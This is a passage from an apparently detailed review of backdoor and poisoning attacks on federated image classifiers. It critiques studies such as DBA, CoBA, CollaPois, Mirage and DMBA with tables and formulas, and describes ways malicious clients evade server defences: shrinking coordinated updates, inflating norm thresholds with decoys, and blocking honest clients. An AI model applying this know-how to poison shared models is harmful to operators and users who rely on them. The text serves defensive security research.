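On the two small CNNs, splitting the trigger lowered the ASR by more than 50 points at the end of the attack, mostly because of how Lian and colleagues tuned the experiment. They had malicious clients make the smallest number of passes over their data that worked well for the whole trigger. For these CNNs it was two, which was often too few for a client with only one piece. The split backdoor worked in some runs and failed almost completely in others. When Lian and colleagues allowed up to six passes and chose the best number for each attack, the split trigger matched the whole one or beat it by up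 to 8.7 points.

When both attacks had the same tuning budget, splitting the trigger changed the ASR by between −16.5 and +18.5 points, and the two extremes came from different placements of the pieces. The comparison with the pixel-matched control was inconclusive. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the split trigger's ASR was 5.8 points higher than the control's at the end of the attack but 1.5 points lower after 100 benign rounds.

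Lian and colleagues also reproduced DBA's single-shot schedule on CIFAR-10, with boosted injections in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. After 100 benign rounds, the split attack kept 8.5 points more ASR than a single attacker who had injected once, which agrees with the original finding. But four attackers who each used the whole trigger kept 22.8 points more than that single attacker. A single attacker who injected four times came within 6.1 points of those four attackers and also kept more ASR than the split attack. DBA's advantage in this setting therefore came from making four injections.

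FCBA's combinations helped a little more. With 14 attackers on CIFAR-10, giving each a different combination instead of the whole trigger raised the ASR by 1.0 point at the end of the attack and by 9.1 points after 100 benign rounds. On Fashion-MNIST, the gains were 0.2 and 1.9 points. The combinations gave a higher ASR in every seed, so Liu and colleagues were probably right that they improve persistence, but using 14 attackers instead of one added roughly 50 to 80 points.

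Their finding about spreading the poison over time also has some support. In Lian and colleagues' experiment, four attackers who joined every round for 20 rounds reached an ASR of 92.0% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, but only 32.0% remained after 100 benign rounds. When about the same number of updates was spread over 200 rounds, the ASR reached 87.0%, but 53.2% remained.

Backdoors also fade less when the clients' pieces of the trigger overlap. When each of the four clients used two neighbouring bars instead of one, so that any three clients covered the whole trigger, the CIFAR-10 backdoors kept 10 to 14 points more after the benign rounds. They lasted about as well as backdoors planted with the whole trigger, although each client used only half of its pixels.

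*BackFed*, a 2025 benchmark, offers some independent support for these results. According to Lian and colleagues, it gave both attacks the same share of malicious clients and found the split trigger weaker, although it did not match the amount of trigger on each image. *BackFed* attributes the difference to random sampling, which prevents DBA's clients from taking part together, as the attack requires.

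### What the model learns from the pieces

The name "distributed backdoor" suggests that the model assembles the pieces into one trigger that works only when complete, and Xie and colleagues encouraged this interpretation. In one of their examples, the model still classified a handwritten 4 correctly with any single bar added, but classified it as a 2 with all four. They also found that the whole trigger, which never appeared in training, had a higher ASR than any piece alone.

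Lian and colleagues tested every subset of the trigger pieces on 60 models in each arm. They counted a model as needing the whole trigger if the ASR was at least 80% with all the pieces and at most 20% with every smaller subset. No model in any arm met this standard.

In models trained on separate pieces, the best single piece had a median of 86% of the whole trigger's ASR, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. One piece alone reached an ASR of 80% in 19 of the 60 models trained on separate pieces, but in none of those trained on the whole trigger. This difference arises because a client that trains on one bar with the label "2" learns to predict "2" from that bar without needing the other three. When a client always trains on the four bars together, its model can spread its response over all of them, so each bar contributes only part of the effect.

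This can be consistent with Xie and colleagues' measurements. They reported that the whole trigger can work well even when some of its pieces do not, and the 86% refers only to the best piece in each model. But it doesn't fit the idea that the pieces reinforce one another. If one piece achieves 86% of the full effect, the four pieces' separate effects will add up to more than the whole trigger's unless the other three barely work, and by the additive standard that is interference. The pieces are mostly substitutes, and having several is useful because some may survive when others fade.

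### Why placement matters

DBA's bars sit only two or three pixels apart. When Lian and colleagues moved them apart, splitting began to help. These are the composition effects on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 after 100 benign rounds:

| Placement of the four bars | Split trigger minus whole trigger |
|---|---|
| Close together in one corner, as in DBA | −9.6 points |
| Eight pixels apart | +3.8 points |
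| One in each corner of the image | +16.6 points |

Moving the bars to the corners raised the split attack's ASR by 28.5 points but the whole trigger's by only 2.3, so the gain depends on splitting the trigger. The gain also appeared with VGG-11 (+10.0 points), on a grayscale version of CIFAR-10 (+18.5) and, much more weakly, on traffic signs (+2.6). In all four cases, the split trigger had the higher ASR in every seed.

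Lian and colleagues do not establish the cause, because the corner layout changes both how far apart the bars are and where they sit in the image. One plausible explanation is that a network responds to four neighbouring bars as if they were nearly the same feature, so the four clients plant slight variations of one small trigger, while bars in different corners may become four distinct triggers. Suppose each bar still works on 40% of images after honest training has weakened its effect. The whole trigger then has an ASR of 40% if all four bars succeed on the same images, but 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%, if they succeed independently.

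One result from the study's repair tests fits this explanation. After a repair that barely changed the backdoors, the whole trigger beat the best single piece by 26 points in the corner layout but only 15 in the compact one, so combining the pieces helped more when they were separated.

Xie and colleagues had found the opposite. DBA had a low ASR when the bars were in the four corners, which they attributed to convolutional networks detecting local patterns and failing to recognise such a widely spaced trigger. This explanation assumes the model has to recognise the whole trigger, which Lian and colleagues' subset tests contradict. Xie and colleagues also gave each client only one heavily boosted update, which may not teach the model an isolated bar well enough. Lian and colleagues tested the corners with repeated, unboosted updates. The corner layout failed for them too on the small CNNs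 with only two passes over the data, ending the attack about 63 points behind the whole trigger. They did not retest it with more passes.

### Robust aggregation and repair

If splitting made updates less conspicuous, it should help most when the server filters them. Lian and colleagues tested four defences with the compact layout. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust held every attack to an ASR below 3%. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the results were:

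| Defence | ASR, whole trigger | ASR, one piece each | Malicious updates accepted, whole trigger | Accepted, one piece each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 9.4% | 3.0% | 5.2% | 3.6% |
| FLAME | 27.7% | 8.8% | 21.8% | 16.6% |
| FLTrust | 20.6% | 6.6% | 63.5% | 58.2% |
| Clipping with noise | 71.5% | 60.7% | 100% | 100% |

The filters accepted slightly fewer updates from the split attack, and its ASR was lower against every defence. This counts against the claim of stealth, although the study did not include RFA or FoolsGold, the two rules that DBA had originally evaded. It also did not test any filter against the corner layout, the one in which splitting helps.

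Repairing a model with several working triggers might stop it from responding to the whole trigger but not to one of the pieces, and a test of the whole trigger alone would miss this. To check for this, Lian and colleagues tested three ways to repair CIFAR-10 models, with 100 clean images available to the server. Two of them, fine-tuning and fine-pruning (removing inactive neurons before fine-tuning), left the backdoors in place. Fine-tuning had removed a plain backdoor in Fenaux and colleagues' experiments, but they used 2,000 clean images.

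Neural Cleanse did better. It searches for a small pattern that sends every image to one class, then retrains the model on clean images that carry this pattern and their correct labels. It lowered the ASR in every configuration, at a cost of 5.6 to 9.6 points of ordinary accuracy:

| Network and layout | Whole trigger, before → after | One piece each, before → after | Best single piece after repair of the split backdoor |
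|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, compact | 87.0% → 20.9% | 86.4% → 11.7% | 4.2% |
| VGG-11, compact | 81.1% → 27.7% | 75.4% → 19.0% | 23.3% |
| ResNet-18, corners | 85.7% → 35.4% | 92.7% → 58.4% | 11.2% |

The repair weakened the single pieces along with the whole trigger. No model still had a piece with an ASR of 50% or more once the whole trigger's ASR had dropped below 20%. On VGG-11, the best piece worked slightly more often than the whole trigger after the repair, so the worry has some basis.

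In the corner layout, the split backdoor survived the repair much better than the one planted with the whole trigger. Its lead grew from 7.1 points before the repair to 23.0 points afterwards, and it was ahead in every seed. Lian and colleagues do not know why. Perhaps a search for one small pattern finds some of the separated bars and misses others.

### How far the experiment reaches

The finding that more malicious clients help the attack is secure, since it held in every comparison and follows from the averaging rule. The finding about placement is less certain, because Lian and colleagues added all the runs with separated trigger pieces after seeing the main results. These were among 365 added runs, which they describe as exploratory. They had planned the other 510 in advance.

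Each configuration had only five seeds. If splitting made no difference, all five would still agree on the direction of the effect one time in 16, so even a unanimous result is modest evidence for a single comparison. The researchers also corrected an error in how their defences handled some of the network's internal statistics, and then repeated all the CIFAR-10 runs that used defences. Twenty of the original 510 runs had failed, all with FLAME on CIFAR-10.

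The study covers image classification under FedAvg, with small patches as triggers and four or 14 attackers. It is a weak test of whether a group beats one skilled attacker. Lian and colleagues tried a single attacker using Neurotoxin, but it did worse than their plain single attacker, perhaps because they used the previous change to the shared model, instead of clean data, to choose which weights to avoid. They also did not test learned triggers or clients that coordinate their updates.

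### Coordinating the updates

Several malicious clients can adjust their updates so that the adjustments cancel in the average, which a single client cannot do. Suppose two clients have the updates (3, 4) and (3, −4), where the first number is the change in the direction of the backdoor. Each update has a length of 5, and their sum is (6, 0). If both clients send (3, 0) instead, the sum is the same, but each update has a length of only 3. The shared model receives the same backdoor, but each update looks less unusual to a server that checks them one by one.

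Lian and colleagues describe a 2024 attack on networks of connected devices that keeps the sum of the malicious updates fixed while shrinking each one. In a 2022 attack that uses DBA, four malicious clients split the trigger, then jointly rotate and scale their updates to get past FLAME. All four took part in every round, so the attack wasn't tested with random client sampling.

CoBA is the journal version of CerP, the attack by Lyu and colleagues that combines a shared, tuned trigger with small updates that differ from one another. Its malicious clients coordinate their updates, but each uses the complete trigger. By default, the attacker controls 20 of 100 clients and the server picks ten per round, so a typical round includes about two malicious clients. According to Lian and colleagues, the paper tests CoBA against 15 defences and reports an ASR above 60% throughout 100 benign rounds.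 Four attackers with a fixed trigger kept an ASR of 53% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, but CoBA had five times as many malicious clients and a learned trigger, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much coordination adds.

CollaPois takes almost the opposite approach and aligns its malicious clients' updates by having the clients share one backdoored model. Four updates of length 1 add up to a length of 4 if they point in the same direction, but only 2 if they are at right angles to one another. Aligned clients can therefore move the global model further without sending larger updates. However, FoolsGold checks for similar updates, and CoBA gives up some alignment to avoid this kind of detection.

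The CollaPois experiments used 3,400 clients for a handwriting task and 5,600 for classifying the sentiment of short texts, with 1% of clients taking part in each round. The attacker controlled between 0.1% and 1% of the clients. At 0.1% on the handwriting task, a malicious client would take part about once every 29 rounds. Federated learning on phones is much closer to this than to DBA's schedule, in which every attacker joins every round. Lian and colleagues list tests against clipping, differential privacy, Krum and the robust learning rate, but they don't list any measurement of how long the backdoor lasts after the attackers leave.

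Coordination is more likely than trigger splitting to make clients truly reinforce each other, because cancelling and aligning updates can help even when the number of clients and updates stays fixed. A matching control would have the same clients plant the same trigger without coordinating. Coordination also adds requirements that the attacker's formal budget leaves out. CoBA's clients must be active at the same time and exchange information over a private channel during training, while DBA's clients only need to agree in advance on who plants which piece.

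## Backdoors alongside untargeted attacks and rival backdoors

Clients that coordinate, as in CoBA, all work towards the same backdoor. An attacker could instead have some clients plant a backdoor while others lower the model's accuracy. Unrelated attackers may also plant backdoors with different target classes in the same model.

A backdoor is useful only if someone deploys the model, and an untargeted attack makes that less likely. An operator who sees accuracy collapse will probably discard the model or return to an earlier version, and the backdoor goes with it. Pan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning*, put both goals into one formula by imagining a single "mastermind" who controls both groups of clients. Let $F$ be the model's average loss on clean data and $F_{\text{trig}}$ its loss on triggered images with the target label.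 The backdoor clients want both to be low and give $F$ a weight of $\lambda$, while the untargeted clients want $F$ to be high. If a share $\rho$ of the malicious clients plant the backdoor, the mastermind in effect minimises

$$\rho\left[\lambda F + (1-\lambda)F_{\text{trig}}\right] - (1-\rho)F = \left[\rho(1+\lambda) - 1\right]F + \rho(1-\lambda)F_{\text{trig}}$$

The bracket in front of $F$ on the right is the group's net interest in ordinary accuracy. With $\lambda$ = 0.5, the group gains from ruining the model if fewer than two thirds of its clients plant the backdoor, gains from preserving it if more do, and has no net interest either way at exactly two thirds.

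### Could an untargeted attack act as a decoy?

An attacker might still combine the two if the conspicuous attack diverted or distorted the server's defence. Suppose the server uses a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. In a round of ten clients, nine honest ones leave a weight at 0 and a backdoor client tries to move it by 1. The server drops the 1, and the weight stays at 0. If the attacker controls a second of the ten clients and has it send a 5, the server drops the 5 and keeps the 1, so the weight moves by 1/8. But this decoy is no better than a second backdoor client, which could send another 1 with the same result because the server would drop only one of them.

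A decoy could do more by changing the server's estimate of what is normal. Suppose the server rejects any update more than three times the average length, honest updates have a length of 1, and a backdoored update has a length of 7. With one backdoored update among ten, the average is 1.6 and the limit is 4.8, so the server rejects it. With two backdoored updates, the limit is 6.6 and the server rejects both. With one backdoored update and one decoy of length 20, the limit rises to 10.5, so the server rejects the decoy and accepts the backdoored update.

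That would be real reinforcement, and the rejected decoy would not harm the model's accuracy. A server that compared updates with the median length, which stays at 1, would reject both. The adaptive filter in *FAROS* may have a similar weakness because it becomes less sensitive when updates disagree, but the paper's tests did not include a decoy.

### A study with all four arms

In *Meta Stackelberg Game*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tested backdoors and untargeted attacks separately and together. They wanted to evaluate a defence, but their results include all four arms needed to calculate the interaction term.

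Li, Li and colleagues used two untargeted attacks. Inner product manipulation (IPM) sends updates that point against the honest ones. If eight honest clients send +1 and two malicious clients send −5, the average is −0.2, and the model moves backwards. Local model poisoning (LMP) also pushes the model away from the result of honest training, but it shapes the malicious updates to get past the server's combining rule. They paired IPM with BFL, a backdoor that uses a whole trigger and, in this study, no boosting, and LMP with DBA, the split-trigger attack.

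Li, Li and colleagues give the malicious clients one joint objective. Let $L_B(w)$ be the average loss of model $w$ on the backdoor clients' poisoned data, and $L_U(w)$ its average loss on the untargeted clients' clean data. Together the clients minimise

$$L_B(w) - L_U(w)$$

If the poisoned data contain only triggered images, a useless model can do well on both parts of a mixed attack's objective. For example, a model that labels every image "truck" has a low loss on triggered images relabelled as trucks and a high loss on most clean ones. With ten equally sized classes, its ASR is 100% and its clean accuracy is 10%. A high ASR in a mixed attack is therefore little evidence of a working backdoor unless clean accuracy is also reasonable.

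The experiments used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 network, with 100 clients and ten picked in each round. Five clients planted the backdoor in the BFL runs, and 20 did in the DBA runs. Ten clients carried out the untargeted attacks according to the main text, but 20 according to an appendix. The table shows results after 500 rounds. "Both" means the backdoor and the untargeted attack together, and the last row for each pair shows meta-RL, a learned defence. When no client planted a backdoor, the ASR was between 3% and 12%, with or without an untargeted attack.

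| Attacks | Server's defence | ASR, backdoor alone | ASR, both | Interaction (points) | Clean accuracy, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPM and BFL | FedAvg (none) | 100.0% | 82.2% | −10.9 | 31.0% |
| IPM and BFL | Trimmed mean | 100.0% | 100.0% | −1.0 | 64.2% |
| IPM and BFL | FLTrust | 100.0% | 100.0% | +0.1 | 69.1% |
| IPM and BFL | Clipping with median | 53.4% | 57.8% | +4.3 | 51.0% |
| IPM and BFL | FLTrust with NeuroClip | 10.6% | 2.7% | −7.0 | 68.2% |
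| IPM and BFL | Meta-RL | 1.4% | 0.3% | +2.4 | 69.5% |
| LMP and DBA | FedAvg (none) | 78.2% | 18.2% | −61.7 | 11.2% |
| LMP and DBA | Trimmed mean | 77.4% | 73.1% | −3.8 | 64.4% |
| LMP and DBA | FLTrust | 80.5% | 76.2% | −3.5 | 70.1% |
| LMP and DBA | Clipping with median | 62.6% | 63.4% | +0.8 | 48.4% |
| LMP and DBA | FLTrust with NeuroClip | 99.5% | 84.2% | −15.0 | 60.3% |
| LMP and DBA | Meta-RL | 28.4% | 21.4% | −0.7 | 69.3% |

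Under FedAvg, the untargeted attacks clearly interfered with the backdoors. LMP reduced the model's accuracy to about the level of guessing, so the backdoor disappeared along with almost everything else the model had learned. LMP raised the ASR slightly when used alone, from 10.0% to 11.7%, but lowered it by 60 points when DBA was present. If the small rise is real, the two attacks have a crossover interaction, which no change of scale can remove.

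Combining IPM with BFL weakened both the backdoor and the untargeted attack. The ASR fell by 18 points to 82.2%, and accuracy was 31.0%, compared with 13.7% under IPM alone. Few operators would deploy a model with 31% accuracy, so the backdoor would be of little use to the attacker.

The trimmed mean and FLTrust blocked most of the damage from the untargeted attacks, and BFL reached 100% ASR with or without IPM. DBA's ASR was below 100% under these rules, and it fell by about four points when the attacker added LMP. It should have risen if LMP had worked as a decoy against the trimmed mean.

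The backdoor's ASR rose only when the server clipped updates and took the median for each weight, by 4.4 points for BFL and 0.8 for DBA. Even without an attack, this defence reduced accuracy to 52.8%, compared with 70.8% under FedAvg. The +2.4 for the learned defence is a floor effect, since the ASR there fell from 1.4% to 0.3%.

Li, Li and colleagues fixed the initial model and the random seeds. This makes the conditions easier to compare, but with one seed we can't tell how much the results would vary, and an increase of four points could easily be noise. They also tested only two pairings, with different numbers of backdoor clients, so the stronger interference between LMP and DBA could come from either attack or from the number of backdoor clients.

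Under FedAvg, each combined attack achieved a lower ASR than the backdoor alone despite having more malicious clients, so a smaller number of malicious clients can't explain the interference. The study did not test the backdoor with all the malicious clients planting it, a comparison that would probably make the combined attacks look worse.

A mixed attack might also help an attacker because many defences address only one of its goals. Against IPM and BFL, FLTrust alone preserved 69.1% accuracy but left the backdoor's ASR at 100%. NeuroClip, which limits the outputs of neurons after training, reduced the ASR to 0.2% or less when used alone, but left the model with 10% accuracy. The attacks did not strengthen each other, since BFL alone also beat FLTrust and NeuroClip cannot stop IPM during training. But combining them forces the server to run two defences, which can interfere with each other.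 Adding NeuroClip to FLTrust stopped BFL but raised the ASR of DBA alone from 80.5% to 99.5%.

### A defence that learns its own settings

The server could tune both defences by hand, but settings tight enough to weaken the backdoor also damage the model. When Li, Li and colleagues tightened a limit on update length from 0.2 to 0.05, DBA's ASR fell from 99.9% to 43.9%, but clean accuracy fell from 63.1% to 36.1%. They therefore trained a program to choose the settings in each round.

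They describe the contest as a Stackelberg game, in which the server commits to a strategy first and the attacker responds. The server does not know what type of attack it faces. In each round, the program chooses how much to shrink long updates, how many extreme values to trim for each weight, and how strongly to clip or prune the model's neurons. It first learns by trial and error in a simulation with ten clients, using images generated from a small sample held by the server. It then adjusts its policy during real training, for 100 rounds on CIFAR-10.

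In lightly adapted notation, the program's goal is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[J\left(\theta + \eta\,\hat{\nabla}_{\theta} J(\tau),\; \phi^*_{\xi},\; \xi\right)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the server's policy, $\xi$ is the type of attack, $\phi^*_\xi$ is that attacker's best response and $J$ is the server's expected reward. The term $\eta\,\hat{\nabla}_{\theta} J(\tau)$ adjusts the policy after the server observes some rounds of training, $\tau$. The solution is therefore a policy that the server can quickly adapt to the attack it faces, which may differ from the best fixed policy for an average attack.

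Meta-RL is a simpler version that learns from fixed attacks instead of attackers that respond to it. Against IPM and BFL it almost eliminated the backdoor, and against LMP and DBA it held the ASR to 21.4%. In both cases, accuracy stayed close to its level without an attack. Both the simulated training and the later adjustment appear necessary. Under IPM, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 12.8% with only the simulated training, 37.6% with only the later adjustment, and 68.6% with both.

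Meta-RL had an advantage in these tests because its training included all four individual attacks, but not the mixtures. The full version, meta-SG, did worse against an adaptive backdoor whose trigger the server did not know, and the ASR was nearly 50% at the end of training. Estimating the trigger and the clients' data during training improved this result. But the server has to reconstruct clients' images from their updates, which conflicts with the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide. Li, Li and colleagues blur the images to reduce this problem.

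### Flipped labels beside a backdoor

An attacker's other clients could lower accuracy by flipping labels instead of manipulating their updates. The mixtures in the *Meta Stackelberg Game* table don't include this attack, and the results for IPM and LMP may not apply to it. Random flips pull the model in many directions, and a client that trains normally on flipped labels sends an update of ordinary size, so averaging would dilute its effect as it dilutes that of a lone backdoor.

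Flipping one class to another could matter more. If the backdoor's target class is "bird", clients that relabel cars as birds could raise the ASR on triggered cars without strengthening the backdoor. Clients that relabel birds as cars might weaken the "bird" response that the backdoor depends on. A test would need to include a run with only the flipped labels and report success rates separately for each class.

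### Backdoors that compete for the same model

Rival backdoors can interfere with each other without damaging ordinary accuracy. *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In* had already reported lower average success rates when uncoordinated attackers poisoned the same dataset. *Infighting in the Dark* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) studied the same problem in federated learning and proposed an explanation.

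A network turns an image $x$ into features $f(x)$, and a classifier $c$ turns those features into a label, $c(f(x))$. Common backdoors give triggered images features far from those of any ordinary class. If two attackers produce nearly the same unusual features, then $f(x_1) \approx f(x_2)$ and the classifier will usually give both images the same label, even if one attacker wants "truck" and the other wants "bird". The attacker with more influence over the shared weights gets its target label, and which attacker that is can change from round to round. By the same reasoning, attackers who share a target class should not have this conflict.

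Li, Zhao and colleagues tested three attackers with different target classes. The server picked ten of 100 clients per round, and the attack lasted 100 rounds, starting after 2,000 rounds of ordinary training. The attackers did not communicate and had to wait for the server to pick them. On CIFAR-10 with no defence, the results were:

| Method used by all three attackers | Mean ASR | Gap between highest and lowest ASR |
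|---|---|---|
| Plain backdoor attack | 31.9% | 87.7 points |
| PGD | 31.3% | 92.8 points |
| Neurotoxin | 53.0% | 90.3 points |
| Chameleon (aims for durable backdoors) | 39.7% | 80.0 points |
| A3FL | 99.5% | 0.2 points |
| Mirage (their new attack) | 99.5% | 0.3 points |

The means don't show how uneven the outcomes were. For the plain attack, the paper also reports that at least one attacker exceeded 90%. Together with the mean and the gap, this implies that the most successful attacker had an ASR of about 90% and the other two about 3% each. Clean accuracy was still 91.8%, so an ordinary test would not reveal the conflict.

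Li, Zhao and colleagues suggest that attackers interfere with each other because they use the same redundant neurons. This would be a drawback of methods like Neurotoxin, which target rarely changed weights. But Neurotoxin's mean ASR on CIFAR-10 was higher than the plain attack's, so targeting those weights does not seem to make the conflict worse. On the more varied CIFAR-100 images, both attacks had a mean ASR of 32.6%.

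A3FL avoided most of the conflict. It tunes the trigger against a model trained to unlearn the backdoor, which may help the backdoor survive when rivals overwrite its changes. However, this tuning also makes triggered images more unusual. BackdoorIndicator, which checks for the effects of such images, reduced A3FL's mean ASR on CIFAR-10 to 70.3%, with a gap of 88.5 points between the highest and lowest attackers. These numbers imply that one attacker's ASR fell to about 11% while the other two stayed above 99%, so the server still had two working backdoors.

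Mirage makes triggered images look to the model like ordinary members of the target class. Each attacker trains a small detector to distinguish real members of that class from triggered images, and tunes the trigger to fool it. A second training term moves the triggered image's features away from those of the original image. Different target classes have different features, so attackers who succeed should no longer compete for the same response.

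Mirage is also the only method in the study with a single-attacker baseline. On CIFAR-10, its ASR was 99.1% with one attacker, 98.8% with three and 98.5% with five. The main comparison gives 99.5% for three attackers, so differences this small may be noise. Mirage largely removed the interference between attackers, but they did not strengthen one another. The plain attack has no single-attacker baseline, so its loss from competition is harder to measure, although the winner's 90% suggests that one attacker could have succeeded alone.

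The attack also achieved a mean ASR of at least 92% against each of the six defences tested, and its backdoors' ASR stayed above 90% for 900 rounds after the attack ended. But a trigger that imitates the target class may work on a clean model, and the study did not report testing this. Li, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a one-round version of Mirage can imitate target features "like adversarial samples". If the full attack partly works this way, its attackers may avoid conflict because they need to change the shared model very little.

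*Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) seems more optimistic about independent attackers. Its attackers also have different triggers and targets, and it reports that the model can learn individual backdoors without harming the main task. That claim is compatible with infighting, since a model may classify ordinary images well even if most of the backdoors fail. According to Li, Zhao and colleagues, this paper also observed conflicts between attackers but did not explain them.

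### Attackers who share their triggers

Attackers who know about one another can try to prevent these conflicts in advance. *Act in Collusion* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents DMBA, an attack in which several clients plant different backdoors with different targets. The attackers inject their backdoors at different times and boost their updates, so they must deal with both similar triggers and interference between successive backdoors.

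Backdoors injected at different times can interfere because a new one may change weights that an older one depends on. Suppose the first attacker moves a weight to +1, where its backdoor works, and the second attacker's backdoor moves it to −1. Nothing in the second attacker's own triggered images discourages this change, but if it also trains on some of the first attacker's images, it has to find a solution that works for both backdoors. Liu, Yang and colleagues report that without this precaution, the ASR of earlier backdoors fell almost to zero while another attacker was injecting a new one.

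DMBA addresses both problems. The attackers make their triggers distinct by altering different colour channels and different parts of the image's frequency pattern. In "backdoor replay", each malicious client also trains on a few of the other attackers' triggered images, each with its attacker's target label.

In the main experiments by Liu, Yang and colleagues, three attackers each injected a backdoor over three rounds. The introduction reports an average attack success rate above 93%, and above 83% after 30 more rounds, but the abstract says all three backdoors were still above 93% after those 30 rounds. For six backdoors, they report an average above 95%, and above 90% after 30 rounds. They say that existing attacks could not keep several backdoors effective under the same conditions.

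Replay reduces conflict between backdoors, but it also gives each one more training. If three attackers each have three injection rounds and replay one another's images, every backdoor appears in nine rounds instead of three. Liu, Yang and colleagues say replay adds no overhead, but the attackers submit more updates containing each backdoor. Lian and colleagues found that spreading a similar number of malicious updates over more rounds also helps a backdoor last. An experiment could separate the effect of extra training from that of reduced conflict by giving each backdoor the same number of poisoned images and rounds, with and without the other attackers' images in the same batches.

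## Preparatory attacks that infer data or remove benign clients

An attacker can also prepare for a backdoor by shrinking honest clients' updates, so that they dilute the backdoor less, or by stopping some of those updates from reaching the server. Any gain from preparation counts as synergy in the two-by-two design, so a better test is whether the attacker could have used the same access for a simpler attack that worked as well.

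### Helping the model converge first

Model replacement works best near convergence, when honest updates are small. An attacker with only one chance to send a boosted update may get that chance much earlier, because the server picks clients at random. *Assisting Backdoor Federated Learning with Whole Population Knowledge Alignment* (Liu, Hu and Shu, 2022) proposed a two-phase attack for this situation. First, malicious clients help the model learn its ordinary task faster. Then one client sends a boosted update containing the backdoor.

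A client whose data have an unusual mix of classes pulls the shared model off course, so the accomplices try to match the mix in the whole population. They can estimate it from the shared model. Training on each class pulls the weights in a characteristic direction, and the combined update is roughly the sum of these pulls, weighted by how common each class is. In simplified notation, the accomplice solves

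$$\hat{p} = \arg\min_{p}\left\lVert \Delta G - \sum_{c} p_c\, g_c \right\rVert, \qquad \sum_c p_c = 1$$

Here $\Delta G$ is the change in the shared model over one round, $g_c$ is the change that training on class $c$ alone would cause, and $p_c$ is the share of the data in class $c$. Suppose training on 7s would change two weights by (1, 0) and training on 1s would change them by (0, 1). If the shared model changed by (0.7, 0.3), about 70% of the data are 7s.

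The accomplice then builds a training set that matches the estimated class shares. It adds altered copies of images in classes where it has too few and discards images where it has too many. Solving for the shares took about four seconds, and the estimates were much closer to the true mix than the clients' own data were. The resulting updates improve the model, so the server has no obvious reason to reject them.

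### Results with and without the first phase

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST digits with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The backdoor was a small white square that made the model classify any digit as 0. The model began to converge at about round 20. The table gives the mean ASR over the ten rounds after the injection.

| Classes in the population | Clients' data | Round of injection | No accomplices | 5% accomplices | 20% accomplices |
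|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally common | Somewhat uneven | 11 | 95.8% | 94.1% | 95.9% |
| Equally common | Very uneven | 11 | 52.9% | 74.0% | 80.6% |
| Unequal | Somewhat uneven | 11 | 15.5% | 44.8% | 66.1% |
| Unequal | Somewhat uneven | 21 | 64.4% | 73.4% | 72.4% |
| Unequal | Very uneven | 11 | 48.7% | 67.1% | 88.3% |
| Unequal | Very uneven | 21 | 70.3% | 73.4% | 85.5% |

With equally common classes and only somewhat uneven data, the backdoor worked without the preparation, which added nothing. In the other settings, 20% accomplices added 28 to 51 points at round 11 but only 8 to 15 points at round 21. The smaller gain at round 21 fits the mechanism, since honest updates are already smaller by then.

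The sizes of these gains are uncertain, partly because the 48.7% in the table has a reported spread of ±41 points. The results without accomplices are also odd. Making some classes up to twice as common as others cut the ASR from 95.8% to 15.5%, yet dividing those data more unevenly among the clients raised it to 48.7%. The two entries of 73.4% for 5% accomplices and their spreads match to the second decimal place, which looks like a copying error.

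The two-phase attack also had five to 20 more malicious clients than the attack it was compared with. With 20 accomplices, an average of two take part in each round, so they send about 20 updates that help the attack before an injection in round 11. The comparison left out a simpler attack in which those clients also plant the backdoor. Lian and colleagues found that adding backdoor clients raised the ASR in every comparison, so the simpler attack might well do better than the two-phase one.

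*Facilitating Early-Stage Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning With Whole Population Distribution Inference* (Liu, Hu and Shu, 2023; journal version) assumes that planting a backdoor requires higher privileges, which the attacker has on only a few devices. But its introduction says backdoors need few privileges, just access to a client's data and the ability to change labels. An accomplice that can rebuild its whole training set could presumably relabel part of it.

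Waiting might be even simpler. With unequal classes and somewhat uneven data, a backdoor injected in round 21 without help reached 64.4%, almost the same as one injected in round 11 with 20 accomplices. The preparation saved the attacker ten rounds, which matters if training is about to end or the server may not pick the backdoor client again.

The study doesn't show that the attacker needs to infer the class shares, either. In half the settings all classes were equally common, which an attacker could have guessed, and the study didn't compare its attack with one whose accomplices assumed equal shares.

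Liu and colleagues also tested two defences, FoolsGold and differential privacy, using equally common classes and somewhat uneven data. As the model converges, honest updates become more alike, so the preparation could lead FoolsGold to penalise honest clients for their similarity. The preparation would then reinforce the backdoor, but the evidence for this is thin. For an injection in round 11, the backdoor failed without accomplices and had an ASR of 14%, 27% and 10% with 5%, 10% and 20% accomplices. Differential privacy did little against either version of the attack, but only the honest clients added noise to their updates. If the server had added the noise, the malicious client could not have avoided it.

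Later work has added little to this result. The survey by Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues describes the attack as injecting backdoors in the later stages of training, which gets its purpose backwards. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) benchmarks 14 attacks, but it starts each one after the model has converged, when this kind of preparation should be of little use.

### Blocking honest clients

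An attacker with access to the network can block updates from selected honest clients, for example by jamming wireless signals or compromising a router. *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Severi, Jagielski and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who does this to lower accuracy on one class, the "target population", without much effect on the others.

Only some clients hold examples of the target class, and blocking those clients does the most damage. If the traffic is encrypted, the attacker can see who takes part in a round but not what they send. It can still join as an ordinary client, receive the shared model and calculate

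$$L_t = \ell(f_{t-1}, D^*) - \ell(f_t, D^*)$$

The attacker measures how much round $t$ reduced the loss $\ell$ on $D^*$, its own sample of the target class. It credits the reduction to every client in that round and averages each client's credits over time. If the loss falls by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 in the three rounds that include one client, but changes little in the rounds that include another, the attacker blocks the first client.

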